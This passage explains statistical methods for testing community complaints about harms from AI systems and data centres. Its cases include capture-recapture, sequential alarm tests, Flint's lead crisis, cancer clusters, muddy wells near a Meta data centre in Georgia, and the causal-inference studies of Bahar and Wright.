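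The same effect can hide a real problem. If a billing fault brings the app 600 more complaints, the share that mention sleep drops to 40 in 800, or 5 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1, even though users' sleep has not improved. The sensible next step after a high ratio is to find out how many users the app has or to survey them.

### Estimating the cases nobody listed

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and counts the marked ones in the next catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method to overlapping lists of patients.

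Suppose a legal-aid clinic has a list of 60 people whom an automated system wrongly refused a benefit. A journalist has a separate list of 50, and 15 people are on both. The clinic therefore knew about 15 of the journalist's 50 cases, or 30 per cent. If it knew about 30 per cent of all cases, its 60 clients imply

60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200 cases

The two lists name 95 different people, so the estimate is that another 105 are on neither.

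The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. If the clinic sends its clients to the journalist, the overlap grows, and 30 shared names would give an estimate of 100, which is too low. If people who have found a lawyer see no need to call a journalist, the overlap shrinks, and 10 shared names would give 300, which is too high. Failing to match the same person across the lists, for example because a name is misspelt, also makes the estimate too high.

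The main danger with estimates from AI incident databases is that they will be too low. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used three databases, with 1,200, 1,478 and 7,027 entries, all made up of incidents reported in the news. Incidents that the news doesn't cover are missing from every list, so comparing the lists would estimate only the number of newsworthy incidents. Comparing a news list with a hospital or court register would work better. Even then, the method can't count people who don't know that an AI system harmed them, because they can't appear on any list.

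### Watching for a group that complains too much

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that a regulator could use, as complaints arrive one by one, to detect as early as possible whether a particular group is being harmed more than others. The test requires reports about one named system and a breakdown of the people who use it, so the paper excludes news-based incident databases. For each group, the test compares the group's share of reports with its share of users, and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the share of reports is larger by more than a chosen factor, β.

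The difficulty is that checking after every report, for dozens of groups, creates many chances of a false alarm. One of their solutions works like a bet. Take a group that makes up 10 per cent of users, and set β to 2, so that the question is whether it sends more than 20 per cent of reports. The analyst stakes an imaginary $1. With a simple fixed betting rule, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4 and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is

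0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 29 in 290, or 10 per cent, however often the analyst looks. If the group really sends 40 per cent of reports, the stake should reach $290 after about 80 of them. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

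Dai and colleagues ran three versions of the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Depending on the version and on β, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have raised an alarm between late February and late April 2021. That is fast, but the researchers ran the tests in hindsight and already knew which side effect to look for.

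Their second test used 2019 US mortgage data, with applicants divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt. The data included no complaints, so they simulated some under three assumptions about who complains. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised an alarm after an average of about 400 to 640 reports, and the groups it flagged first had actually suffered the harm 1.65 to 1.70 times as often as average. With β at 1.8, the average rose to between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

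Inferring a group's risk from its over-representation also requires assuming a limit, *b*, on the ratio of any group's reports per harm to the average. If the test shows that a group is over-represented by a factor of β, its risk is at least β ÷ *b* times the average. With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. In the least favourable mortgage simulation, where the applicants in the worst financial shape complained most, *b* was as high as 2.7. Even a β of 1.8 then shows only that the group's risk is at least 0.67 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm. The betting test still found badly affected groups in that simulation, but a faster, approximate version, with β at 1.6, flagged groups whose average risk was only 1.05 times the norm.

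The test can also miss diffuse harms, because it compares groups with one another. In the toy state, complaints from the 20,000 households would stand out, since they are 2 per cent of the total. If the utility had instead put the same charge on every bill in the state, each area would complain in proportion to its size and the test would not detect the harm.

### Who stays silent

Most drug reactions go unreported, even though medicine has official reporting channels and trained observers. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 per cent reached the national monitoring programme.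 By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Multiplying reports by a standard factor to account for unreported cases is unsafe because reporting rates vary so much. A hundred reports would mean about 140 cases at the Australian rate and 2,500 at the Canadian one. Trends are also hard to interpret. Reports of serious drug reactions to the US regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as prescriptions, which could mean that drugs became more dangerous or that people became more willing to report reactions.

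Reporting rates also differ between groups. Mengesha and colleagues expect cases to reach the databases more often when the victim is vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. If two towns in the toy state each have 10,000 harmed households, and 5 per cent complain in the richer town but only 1 per cent in the poorer one, the regulator gets 500 letters from the first and 100 from the second. The richer town has half the households and 83 per cent of the letters, an over-representation of 1.67. But its households are also 1.67 times as likely as average to report, so β ÷ *b* is 1 and the apparent difference in harm disappears. To find this out, the regulator has to contact a random sample of households that didn't write.

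### Publicity and campaigns

Counts of complaints largely follow the news, and an organised campaign can inflate them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention to AI brings in more incident reports, which can look like a rise in harm. The paper also notes that incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that growing under-reporting is probably the larger effect. There is some evidence that attention increases reports. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, a typical rise in Google searches for the word was associated with 88 per cent more recorded incidents, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Dividing incidents by the volume of AI news partly corrects for changes in attention. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that reported incidents were rising but that their share of all AI news events was stable.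 This suggests a stable rate of incidents per use only if coverage of AI grows in step with its use.

Analysts can calculate how much distortion it would take to explain a result. In the sleep example, an app with 160 other complaints would normally have about 8 sleep complaints, but this one had 40. Publicity alone could explain the ratio of 4 only if it made the app's users nearly five times as likely to report lost sleep. An effect that large is plausible in the week after a television exposé but much less plausible in an ordinary month. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes similar bounds for harm rates drawn from incident databases.

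Campaigns are a more serious threat to the sequential test, which treats each report as separate evidence. Under the simple betting rule above, 17 reports in a row from one group would raise the stake past $290 and set off the alarm, even if all 17 people had signed the same leaflet. Counting households instead of letters helps, as does asking for something that can be checked, such as a bill or a chat transcript. But extra paperwork deters people who were already unlikely to complain. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) warns that vague or overly broad requirements can have the opposite effect, swamping a reporting system with poor-quality reports.

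A campaign can increase the number of letters far more easily than it can change the documents enclosed with them, so the regulator in the toy state should record when each charge first appeared as well as when the letter arrived. Suppose 400 letters come in the week after a television report, but the enclosed bills show a $30 charge that began months earlier, when the substation opened. The publicity explains why the letters came that week, but it did not cause the charge.

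## Checking a local complaint against the statistics

Once a regulator has many genuine letters, the obvious next step is to check whether the official figures for the area show the same problem. This comparison can go wrong in two opposite ways. The figures may combine harmed people with people who were never exposed, which can lead officials to tell a harmed town that nothing is wrong. Officials may also mistake chance for harm, because among thousands of towns a few will have unusually many cases each year by luck alone. Public health agencies have long experience with both mistakes, mostly from work on lead and cancer.

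### How ZIP codes hid the lead in Flint

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply from Lake Huron to the Flint River to save money. The river water was more corrosive and was treated incorrectly, as *An Intercategorical Ecology of Lead Exposure* describes, and lead levels in the tap water rose. Residents protested for months. State officials looked at children's blood tests and concluded that the switch had made no discernible difference.

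The officials had averaged the tests by ZIP code. Richard Sadler, a geographer who mapped the data for the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha, explained in The Conversation (2016) why that failed. Flint's water system covers almost exactly the same area as the city, but a third of the homes with a Flint ZIP code lie outside it. The state's figures therefore included one home without city water for every two that had it.

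Sadler and Hanna-Attisha mapped each child by home address. Their paper, *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water Crisis* (Hanna-Attisha and colleagues, 2016), compared blood lead levels in the same months of 2013 and 2015. The share of young children in the city with elevated blood lead rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent, while there was no significant change outside the city.

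The ZIP codes probably don't explain the whole failure. If the share outside the city had stayed at 1 per cent, the mixed figure would still have nearly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.6 per cent, a rise of 1.7 points instead of 2.5. But splitting that rise among seven ZIP codes, each with only a few affected children, would have made it harder to see. Blood lead also varies with the seasons. In *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)*, Laidlaw, Filippelli and colleagues (2016) discuss this pattern together with lead in soil. Officials who expected no effect could easily have attributed a modest rise to summer.

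Comparing Flint with other places would not have shown the harm either. Bridge Michigan's *Far from Flint, lead remains an irreversible scourge* reports that nearly 15 per cent of the children tested in five Detroit ZIP codes in 2013 had elevated lead, about three times Flint's share after the switch. Flint's level was unremarkable, and the evidence of harm was the change among children who drank the water. That change is also hard to see in the long-run trend. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint children under six with elevated lead fell from 5.42 per cent in 2011 to 1.85 per cent in 2019, despite an increase in the summer of 2014.

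Sadler, in *Misalignment Between ZIP Codes and Municipal Boundaries*, found that ZIP codes put 49 per cent of Michigan's population in the wrong municipality. ZIP codes exist to organise mail delivery, but Sadler thinks they are adequate for things that vary over large areas, such as regional employment. To check a complaint about a water supply or a utility's charge, the analyst needs the boundary of the water system or the utility's territory.

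### Grouped figures and individual people

Even with accurate boundaries, a pattern among places may not hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is the ecological fallacy. The classic demonstration is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to calculate how strongly illiteracy correlated with being foreign-born and with being Black, first across individuals, then across the 48 states, then across the Census Bureau's nine groups of states. A negative correlation means that one measure tends to rise as the other falls.

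| Unit of analysis | Foreign-born and illiterate | Black and illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.118 | 0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | 0.773 |
| 9 divisions | −0.619 | 0.946 |

Immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the existing residents could read. The relationship between being Black and being illiterate had the same direction at every level, but grouping people turned it from weak to nearly perfect.

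Comparing counties with and without data centres can mislead in a similar way. Developers like cheap rural land, and rural homes often rely on private wells. Counties with data centres could therefore have more muddy wells than other counties even if none of those wells were near a data centre.

A boundary can also cut a cluster in half. Suppose a data centre sits on a county line, and each county has 2,000 wells, 200 of them within a mile of the site. Of the 400 wells that close, 40 (10 per cent) are muddy, compared with 2 per cent everywhere else.

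| Area | Wells | Muddy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either county | 2,000 | 56 | 2.8% |
| A district drawn around the site | 500 | 42 | 8.4% |
| Within a mile of the site | 400 | 40 | 10% |

When a county line splits a cluster of cases, neither county may look unusual. Geographers call the effect of boundaries on results the modifiable areal unit problem, and it also affects estimates of how data centres change electricity prices. Foster, Lavery and colleagues (2022) warn that the choice of boundaries can accidentally create or hide a cluster in *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, the current guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They describe a common remedy, which is to repeat the analysis at several scales and see whether the result changes. They also tell health departments to check neighbouring areas, including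 those across a state line.

Trying many boundaries carries the same risk as testing many subgroups, so it is safer to base the main boundary on the exposure, such as the pipes, the tariff or the distance from the site, before looking at who was harmed.

### Thirty alarms from nothing

The United States has a little over 3,000 counties. If an analyst tests each one for an excess of some harm and flags any result that luck would produce only 1 per cent of the time, about

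3,000 × 0.01 = 30

counties will be flagged even if nobody anywhere has been harmed. Each of the 30 will have residents who know the cases by name, and a local reporter can truthfully write that the odds against such a result were a hundred to one.

Small places are the most likely to have extreme rates by chance. Suppose a harm strikes an average of one person in 1,000 each year, wherever they live. A county of 1,000 people will average one case a year, but in about 8 per cent of years it will have three or more, at least triple its average rate. It will have none in 37 per cent of years. A county of 100,000 will average 100 cases a year and will practically never have 300. So small counties tend to fill both the top and the bottom of any ranking by rate.

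Residents who notice a cluster unintentionally bias the count, because they choose which streets and years to include after seeing the cases. A test on the same cases that prompted the complaint will therefore nearly always make the cluster look unusual, even if it arose by chance.

Suppose the analyst flags 45 counties instead of 30. Chance alone would produce about 30, with a standard deviation of about 5.4, so 45 is strong evidence that some of the counties have a real problem. This calculation treats counties as independent, but neighbouring counties share weather and employers, so the true standard deviation is larger. The analyst can't tell from the list which 15 or so counties have a real problem. The best way to find out is to test the 45 again with the following year's data. Fewer than one of the 30 false alarms should be flagged again, while a county with a large and continuing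 harm probably will be.

A stricter threshold also cuts false alarms. At 1 in 3,000, the analyst would expect only one false alarm. But Foster and colleagues point out that a stricter test misses more real differences. A test that strict would probably never detect a harm of a few dollars a month in a small county.

### What became of 428 suspected cancer clusters

Americans report more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters to state health departments each year. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, collected every public report they could find of a state or federal investigation between 1990 and 2011 that began because residents thought there was too much cancer. They found 428 investigations in 38 states, covering 567 types or groups of cancer.

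- The investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of the 567, or 13 per cent.
- Three investigations linked the cancer to a suspected exposure, with varying confidence.
- One investigation found a clear cause.

The clear case was an excess of pleural cancer, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around Charleston, South Carolina. Of the 19 patients, 12 had worked at the naval shipyard, where asbestos was the obvious suspected cause. Doctors already knew that asbestos caused this disease, so researchers learned nothing new about it even from this success.

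These figures justify scepticism about cancer clusters, but they don't show that the other 427 communities were wrong. Residents often named no suspected exposure for investigators to test, and half of the reports on brain cancer listed none. Cancer can take decades to appear, and by then many of the exposed people have moved away. A town also has few cases of any one cancer, so an investigation can easily miss a real effect. The reports are an uneven sample too, because Illinois and Texas supplied 60 per cent of them, while New York conducted many investigations that it didn't publish.

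It would be a mistake to treat 3 in 428 as the chance that a complaint about AI or a data centre is justified. Unlike leukaemia, a new charge on a utility bill appears within a month or two, reaches everyone in the territory, and has a cause the utility knows.

### The steps in the CDC's guidance

The CDC's procedure has three phases. CDC's *Phased Approach to Respond to Community Inquiries* sets out ten yes-or-no questions for the second, which is where most of the checking happens. In order, a health department should:

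1. **Record the complaint.** Staff use a standard form to note the types of cancer, the number of cases, the ages at diagnosis, the area, the period and any environmental worry. The department and the community each name a contact person.
2. **Compare the cases with the number expected.** Staff multiply the number of residents in each age group by the state's cancer rate for that age, and add up the results. They then ask whether the observed number is higher, and whether the difference is statistically significant.
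3. **Look for a pattern.** Four more questions ask whether particular years account for the excess, whether deaths are unusual, whether cases concentrate in one place, and whether cancers with similar causes are also high in the area or next door.
4. **Examine the suspected exposure separately.** The last four questions ask whether anyone has raised an environmental concern, whether the contaminant could plausibly reach people and cause this cancer, whether published research supports the link, and whether the timing fits.
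5. **Decide.** If every answer is no, the department writes to the person who complained and keeps monitoring. If there are more cases than expected and any other answer about the cases is yes, it investigates further. If any answer about the environment is yes, it brings in the relevant agency, even when there is no excess of cancer.
6. **Ask whether a study could answer the question.** Only then does the department check that there are enough people and data, set up a committee of residents, and write a case definition and a hypothesis.
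7. **Choose a design.** A description of each patient suits a handful of cases. A comparison of patients with similar people who are well suits a rare disease with an unknown cause. Following exposed and unexposed people over time suits a known exposure.

The guidance illustrates the second step with a county that has 650 cases against an expected 656. The ratio is 0.99, with a 95 per cent range of 0.92 to 1.07, which shows no sign of an excess. A neighbourhood with 6 cases against an expected 3 has a ratio of 2, but the same formula gives a range of 0.7 to 3.9, so its rate could be slightly below normal or nearly four times normal. Foster and colleagues therefore say that statistical significance should not be the deciding factor.

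The fifth step is the most worth copying for AI harms. Small places rarely have a statistically significant excess, so a department that waited for one before asking about the factory next door would almost never ask. With the two lists of questions, an official can deal with a leaking pipe or an improper charge while the count is still inconclusive.

### Woburn

One of the three linked clusters was childhood leukaemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, where officials might never have counted the cases without the residents. Anne Anderson, whose son fell ill with leukaemia in 1972, kept meeting nearby families whose children had the same diagnosis, and she suspected the tap water. In 1979 the state closed two of the town's wells, G and H, after tests found industrial solvents in them. Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, gathered a list of cases and mapped them. The state's health department then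 did a formal count, and its 1981 study found 12 cases where 5.3 were expected. The CDC's formula gives a ratio of 2.3, with a range from 1.2 to 3.7.

Residents later helped with a telephone survey run by Harvard statisticians. *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen, 1986) used the survey to link leukaemia to water from the wells. Critics objected that volunteers from the town might have influenced the answers.

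A later state study compared children who had leukaemia with children who did not. The odds that the mother had potentially received contaminated water during pregnancy were 8.33 times as high for the children with leukaemia, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67. The risk increased with the amount of exposure in pregnancy, and this trend was statistically significant. The child's own exposure from birth to diagnosis showed no association with the disease. Goodman and colleagues add that the excess was in boys and not girls, while in the third linked cluster, at Toms River in New Jersey, it was in girls and not boys. A real cause could produce this pattern, but so could chance in small subgroups.

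Anderson could not have worked out from her own street that 5.3 cases were expected. The health department had no reason to look at Woburn until someone told it which disease, which neighbourhood and which wells. The residents were right about the excess and probably right about the water, although the statistical evidence about the water is still thin.

### Steadying the figures from small places

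If small counties produce wild estimates, one remedy is to pull each estimate towards the general mean, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose a survey finds that households in one county pay $20 a month more because of a data centre, with a standard error of $10. The mean across all counties is $2, and the true county figures vary around it with a standard deviation of $5. The weight on the county's own estimate is

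5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2

and the adjusted estimate is

$2 + 0.2 × ($20 − $2) = $5.60

True effects of $20 are rare if counties typically differ by about $5, while survey errors of $10 or more are common, so the $20 estimate is more likely to be a modest effect plus a large error. If a bigger survey reduced the standard error to $2, the weight would be 0.86 and the adjusted estimate about $17.50. Across many counties, the adjusted figures are closer to the truth on average than the raw ones, and they keep the smallest counties from dominating the rankings.

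But shrinkage can hide the kind of harm this method is supposed to find. It assumes that most counties are fairly alike and that extreme ones are rare, but diffuse harms are often lopsided. If the county's true figure is $20, the shrunken estimate will average about $5.60, and an agency that investigates only estimates above $10 will probably never visit. Estimates for the counties with the fewest survey responses are pulled most strongly towards the mean, so harms in poor and rural places are the most likely to be missed.

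One solution is to shrink towards the mean of similar places, chosen beforehand. If counties where the utility has recently built lines for a data centre average $15, with the same spread of $5, the estimate becomes

$15 + 0.2 × ($20 − $15) = $16

The survey result is the same, but the estimate is nearly three times as large. The choice of comparison group affects the estimate more here than the county's own data does, so an agency should publish which group it used, along with the raw $20 figure and its standard error.

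Pooling several years of data has a similar drawback. Health departments usually calculate cancer rates over five or ten years because a single year has too few cases. That is sensible for cancer, but a ten-year average would have hidden what happened in Flint in the summer of 2014.

### Muddy wells in Newton County, Georgia

In 2018 Meta broke ground on a data centre about 1,000 feet from the home of Beverly and Jeff Morris, who use a private well. Tan reports in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working within months. Within a year the water had slowed to a trickle, and Jeff Morris eventually traced the trouble to sediment. By 2025 they had spent $5,000 on the problem and could not afford the $25,000 for a new well. In September 2026 they and three other families sued Meta and the local development authority, alleging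 that clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt.

The harm to the Morrises is well documented. A reporter from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) saw the brown water they flush from their filter every two days and the tank they use to fetch water for their horses. But nobody has publicly shown what caused the harm. The development authority did not study the wells before construction, so there is no baseline. Meta says that all its water comes from the local utility, and that a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' land.

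Meta's study is relevant evidence, although Meta paid for it and has described its findings with growing confidence. In 2025 the company called an effect on the groundwater "unlikely". By May 2026, according to the Atlanta station WSB-TV (2026), it was saying that the data centre had had no impact on the residents. The direction of groundwater flow is a good argument against silt travelling from the site through the aquifer, but a weaker one against the possibility that blasting loosened sediment already in or around the wells.

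WSB-TV's reporter also went door to door. One neighbour, Victor Chafin, said that his well used to turn muddy after some rain but now did so after very little, and that he couldn't say the data centre was to blame. A homeowner across the street said his own water was fine. Wells a few hundred feet apart can differ in depth and age, so neither account is enough to show whether the data centre affected the local wells.

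The CDC's steps would turn this into an answerable question. The case definition might be a private well whose water was clear before 2018 and now exceeds a set level of cloudiness in a laboratory test. The denominator would be every private well within, say, a mile of the site, whether or not its owner has complained. The site lies along the line between Newton and Morgan counties, so a count that stopped at the county line would repeat the mistake in the invented example above. The expected number of cases would come from wells of similar depth and age in similar ground several miles away.

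Suppose there are 40 wells within a mile, and 5 per cent of rural wells in the region are muddy anyway. Two muddy wells would then be normal, and four or more would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time, so four affected families would be weak evidence by themselves. If a complete survey found eight muddy wells, the ratio of observed to expected muddy wells would be 4, with a range from 1.7 to 7.3, and chance would be a poor explanation.

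Next the investigators could check whether the problem fades with distance or follows the direction of the groundwater. Foster and colleagues list several tests designed for a single suspected source. Dated records, such as a 2019 receipt for a new washing machine, would also help establish when the problem began. People who have followed the dispute may misremember when their water changed.

An official body would have to choose to do this. The Environmental Protection Agency promised in May 2026 to look into the reports, but it has also said that neither it nor the state regulates private wells. UGA Extension (2026), the University of Georgia's advisory service, recommends that residents near other proposed sites test their wells before construction starts, but warns that a later change in the water wouldn't prove that a data centre caused it.

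The families' lawsuit also alleges noise, which is easier to investigate than silt. An inspector can take readings at several distances, at night, and again when the cooling equipment or generators are off. Readings with the equipment off come close to showing what the sound level would be without it, a comparison nobody can make for a well. Over open ground, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 60 decibels at 250 feet becomes about 48 at 1,000 feet. A hum that matters only at 3 a.m. may not show up in a daily average, and the usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound.

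### How much water, and compared with what

Much of the public argument about the Morrises' well has been about how much water Meta uses, which is a separate question. Sediment from construction would be a problem even if the finished building used no water. High water use could harm households on the public supply miles away, through higher rates or rationing.

The figures for Meta's water use conflict. Tan reports that a data centre like this one typically uses about 500,000 gallons a day and quotes the head of the county's water authority, who put Meta's share at about 10 per cent of the county's total. WSB-TV gives 102,000 gallons a day and 2 per cent. Both pairs of figures imply a county total of about 5 million gallons a day, so the sources differ on Meta's own use. The utility's meter reading for the same month would settle it.

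Tan also reports that the county is on course for a water deficit by 2030 and that water rates will rise by 33 per cent over two years. The deficit and higher rates would affect people who live nowhere near the site, and Meta would be only one of several causes, since nine more companies had applied to build data centres in the county. The forecasts are uncertain. Newton County and the City of Covington (2024) warn readers of their joint water analysis not to base policy or budgets on its projections alone.

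National figures are of little use for checking a local complaint about water. US data centres used 449 million gallons a day in 2021, or 0.14 per cent of the country's water use, according to UGA Extension. In the same year, Google's data centres used about a quarter of the water used in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000 (Fortune, 2026). A figure for the typical data centre can also mislead. A Virginia study cited by WSB-TV found that most use less than 7 million gallons a year, about as much as a large office building. The Google site that used the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, passing that annual total in three days.

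Local figures can be badly wrong as well. In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole local population. Hao (2025) has since corrected this. A Chilean government document had given residential water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. With the right units, the calculation is

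5,329,584,000 litres ÷ 5,097,946,720 litres = 1.045

so the data centre could have used slightly more water than the 88,000 residents.

Dividing the total by the number of residents would have caught the error. The original figure implied that each resident used 58 litres a year, which is less than a glass of water a day for drinking, washing and everything else. The corrected figure is about 159 litres a day, which is plausible. This check takes a minute and works equally well on figures from a company, a campaigner or a government. In Georgia, Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) concedes that an unclear letter from the county caused misunderstandings about how much water another data centre could use.

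Even the corrected ratio is disputed. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the critique that led to the correction, puts the data centre's use at 0.22 times the city's and 3 per cent of the municipal system that supplies it. The gap probably comes mainly from Hao's use of the most that Google could have drawn, 169 litres a second all year round. Hao defends the maximum because the data centre was only a proposal and there is no agreed discount. That is reasonable for a sentence about what "could" happen, but it isn't an estimate of likely use. Hao also compares the data centre with residential use alone, which makes the ratio larger than a comparison with the whole system would.

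The corrected claim is still serious, even though the original was absurd. WIRED (2025), in an article that Undark republished that December, noted that a single facility requesting more water than a city's residents use is still asking for a lot, particularly in a country near its fifteenth straight year of drought. A court ordered Google to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer, and the company halted the project. No household in Cerrillos lost water to the project, so the case is evidence about a forecast, whereas the Morrises' jars of brown water are evidence of a harm whose cause is still in dispute.

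## Separating AI's effect from other causes and adding it up nationally

The dispute over the Morrises' well depends on what their water would be like now if Meta had never started building. Nobody can observe that, so an investigator has to estimate it. The well's own past can be a misleading comparison because droughts and ageing pumps also change wells, and wells several miles away may always have been different. Economists face the same problem with bills and jobs, and three of their methods work better than either comparison alone.

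### Difference-in-differences

The simplest of the three compares changes instead of levels. An analyst studying electricity bills would:

1. choose the exposed and unexposed households before looking at their bills;
2. work out each group's average bill before and after the data centre opened;
3. subtract "before" from "after" in each group;
4. subtract the unexposed group's change from the exposed group's.

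With invented monthly bills, the result is $2:

| Households | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data centre | $120 | $137 | +$17 |
| Far from it | $110 | $125 | +$15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +$2 |

The two groups started $10 apart, but the third step removes any fixed difference between them. The method assumes the two groups were on parallel paths, meaning that without the data centre the nearby bills would also have risen by $15. The usual sign that this assumption fails is a gap that was already widening. If nearby bills had been rising $2 a year faster than distant ones since long before construction, the data centre may have added nothing. A steady gap before construction doesn't prove the assumption, because something else, such as a charge for storm repairs, might have raised only the nearby bills in the same year.

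Hanna-Attisha's study of Flint used the same logic when it set the rise in blood lead inside the city against the flat figures outside.

### Counties that were already growing

Data centre developers want cheap land, power and fibre-optic cable, and they tend to find them in places that are doing well. Economists call this selection, and it can make a data centre look responsible for growth that would have happened without it.

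*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimated the effect of data centres on employment in 93 US counties that got their first large one between 2008 and 2024. These counties were already growing faster than others. From 2003 to 2007, private employment grew by 13.6 per cent in them and 7.8 per cent elsewhere. A standard regression that ignored this difference estimated that a data centre raised private employment by 15 per cent. Bahar and Wright then compared each host county with a "synthetic" county, a weighted average of counties without data centres whose employment had followed the same path before the data centre opened. This comparison gave an increase of 4.2 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the first estimate was probably due to the selection of faster-growing counties.

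Bahar and Wright (2026) have since changed the method and most of the results. Their revised brief, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, covers about 1,500 facilities, up from about 770, with employment data from 2003 to 2024. It compares places that got a data centre with 52 places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. Both groups had passed the developers' screening, so the cancelled sites should better show how the host counties would have grown without a data centre.

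Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 per cent in data processing and 43 per cent in telecommunications relative to the cancelled sites. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. The employment percentages are large because the industries are small. A typical host county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, which implies that it started with only a few hundred in these industries.

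The May 2026 version had implied about 4,400 extra private jobs in the median host county after six years, and wages about 3 per cent higher. Its job figure isn't directly comparable with the revised one, because it covers every private industry and the revised figure appears to cover only the two that grew. But the wage gain disappeared with a larger sample and a new comparison group, which is a good reason to treat even the revised numbers as tentative.

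The new design has its own assumption, which is that developers cancelled for reasons unrelated to the local economy. If they pulled out of places whose prospects had worsened, those places would have grown slowly anyway, and the comparison would still overstate the jobs. If prosperous residents blocked the projects, it would understate them. With only 52 cancelled sites, a few unusual ones could also move the result. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings, though the brief concludes that industry advocates exaggerate the jobs.)

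Selection can hide harms as well as inflate benefits. If developers favour areas where power is getting cheaper, a simple comparison might show bills falling near data centres even if the data centres had kept those bills higher than they would otherwise have been.

### Event studies

A single before-and-after figure can't show when an effect arrives. Event studies line up every place by the year its own data centre opened, then calculate the gap between exposed and unexposed places separately for each year before and after. Bahar and Wright's earlier version did this with the synthetic twins:

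| Years since opening | Gap in all private jobs | Gap in information-sector jobs |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| −1 | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| 0 | +0.4% | +2.0% |
| 2 | +1.4% | +10.4% |
| 4 | +2.5% | +11.6% |
| 6 | +4.0% | +23.5% |

An evaluation that stopped after the first year would have found almost nothing. Harms can build up in the same way. If a firm stops hiring juniors, the first sign may be a shortage of experienced staff some years later, which a one-year study would miss.

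The method assumes parallel paths, as before, and that nobody reacted before the recorded date. A gap that opens before the event suggests that one of these assumptions has failed. In the simple regression, the host counties were already moving toward their later level for at least three years before opening, so Bahar and Wright switched to synthetic twins. The flat gaps in the table's first two rows are weaker evidence for the assumptions than they look, because the procedure chose the twins to match those years.

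A better test is to pretend that each data centre opened three years early and look for an effect that shouldn't exist. Total employment showed no such effect, but information-sector employment rose by 5.7 per cent before the recorded opening. Late dates may partly explain this rise. Most of the dates came from the edit history of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, and volunteers sometimes added a building a year or two after it was finished.

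Because the data end in 2024, the sixth-year figures also come only from counties whose first large data centre opened by 2018, so they provide little evidence about the campuses that companies have built for AI since. Individual counties also varied widely around the average. The typical 95 per cent range for a single county in year six ran from a loss of 9 per cent to a gain of 19 per cent, which is too wide for a county official to use as a forecast.

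### Instrumental variables

Sometimes no comparison group is good enough, because the places that got data centres differ from all the others in ways nobody recorded. An analyst can then look for an instrument, which is something that made a data centre more likely but could not affect the outcome in any other way. An old fibre-optic route might be one. For example, 30 per cent of counties on the route might have a data centre, compared with 10 per cent of other counties, and the counties on the route might have gained an average of 40 more information-sector jobs than the others.

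1. The route raised the chance of having a data centre by 20 percentage points.
2. The route raised employment by 40 jobs per county.
3. If the route affected jobs only through data centres, each data centre brought 40 ÷ 0.20 = 200 jobs.

Weak instruments are risky because the division magnifies errors. If the route had raised the chance by only 1 point, any error in the 40 would be multiplied by 100. The assumption in the third step is also hard to defend, because fast internet attracts other businesses too. It may have failed if the instrument predicts things it shouldn't, such as growth before data centres existed or growth in unrelated industries.

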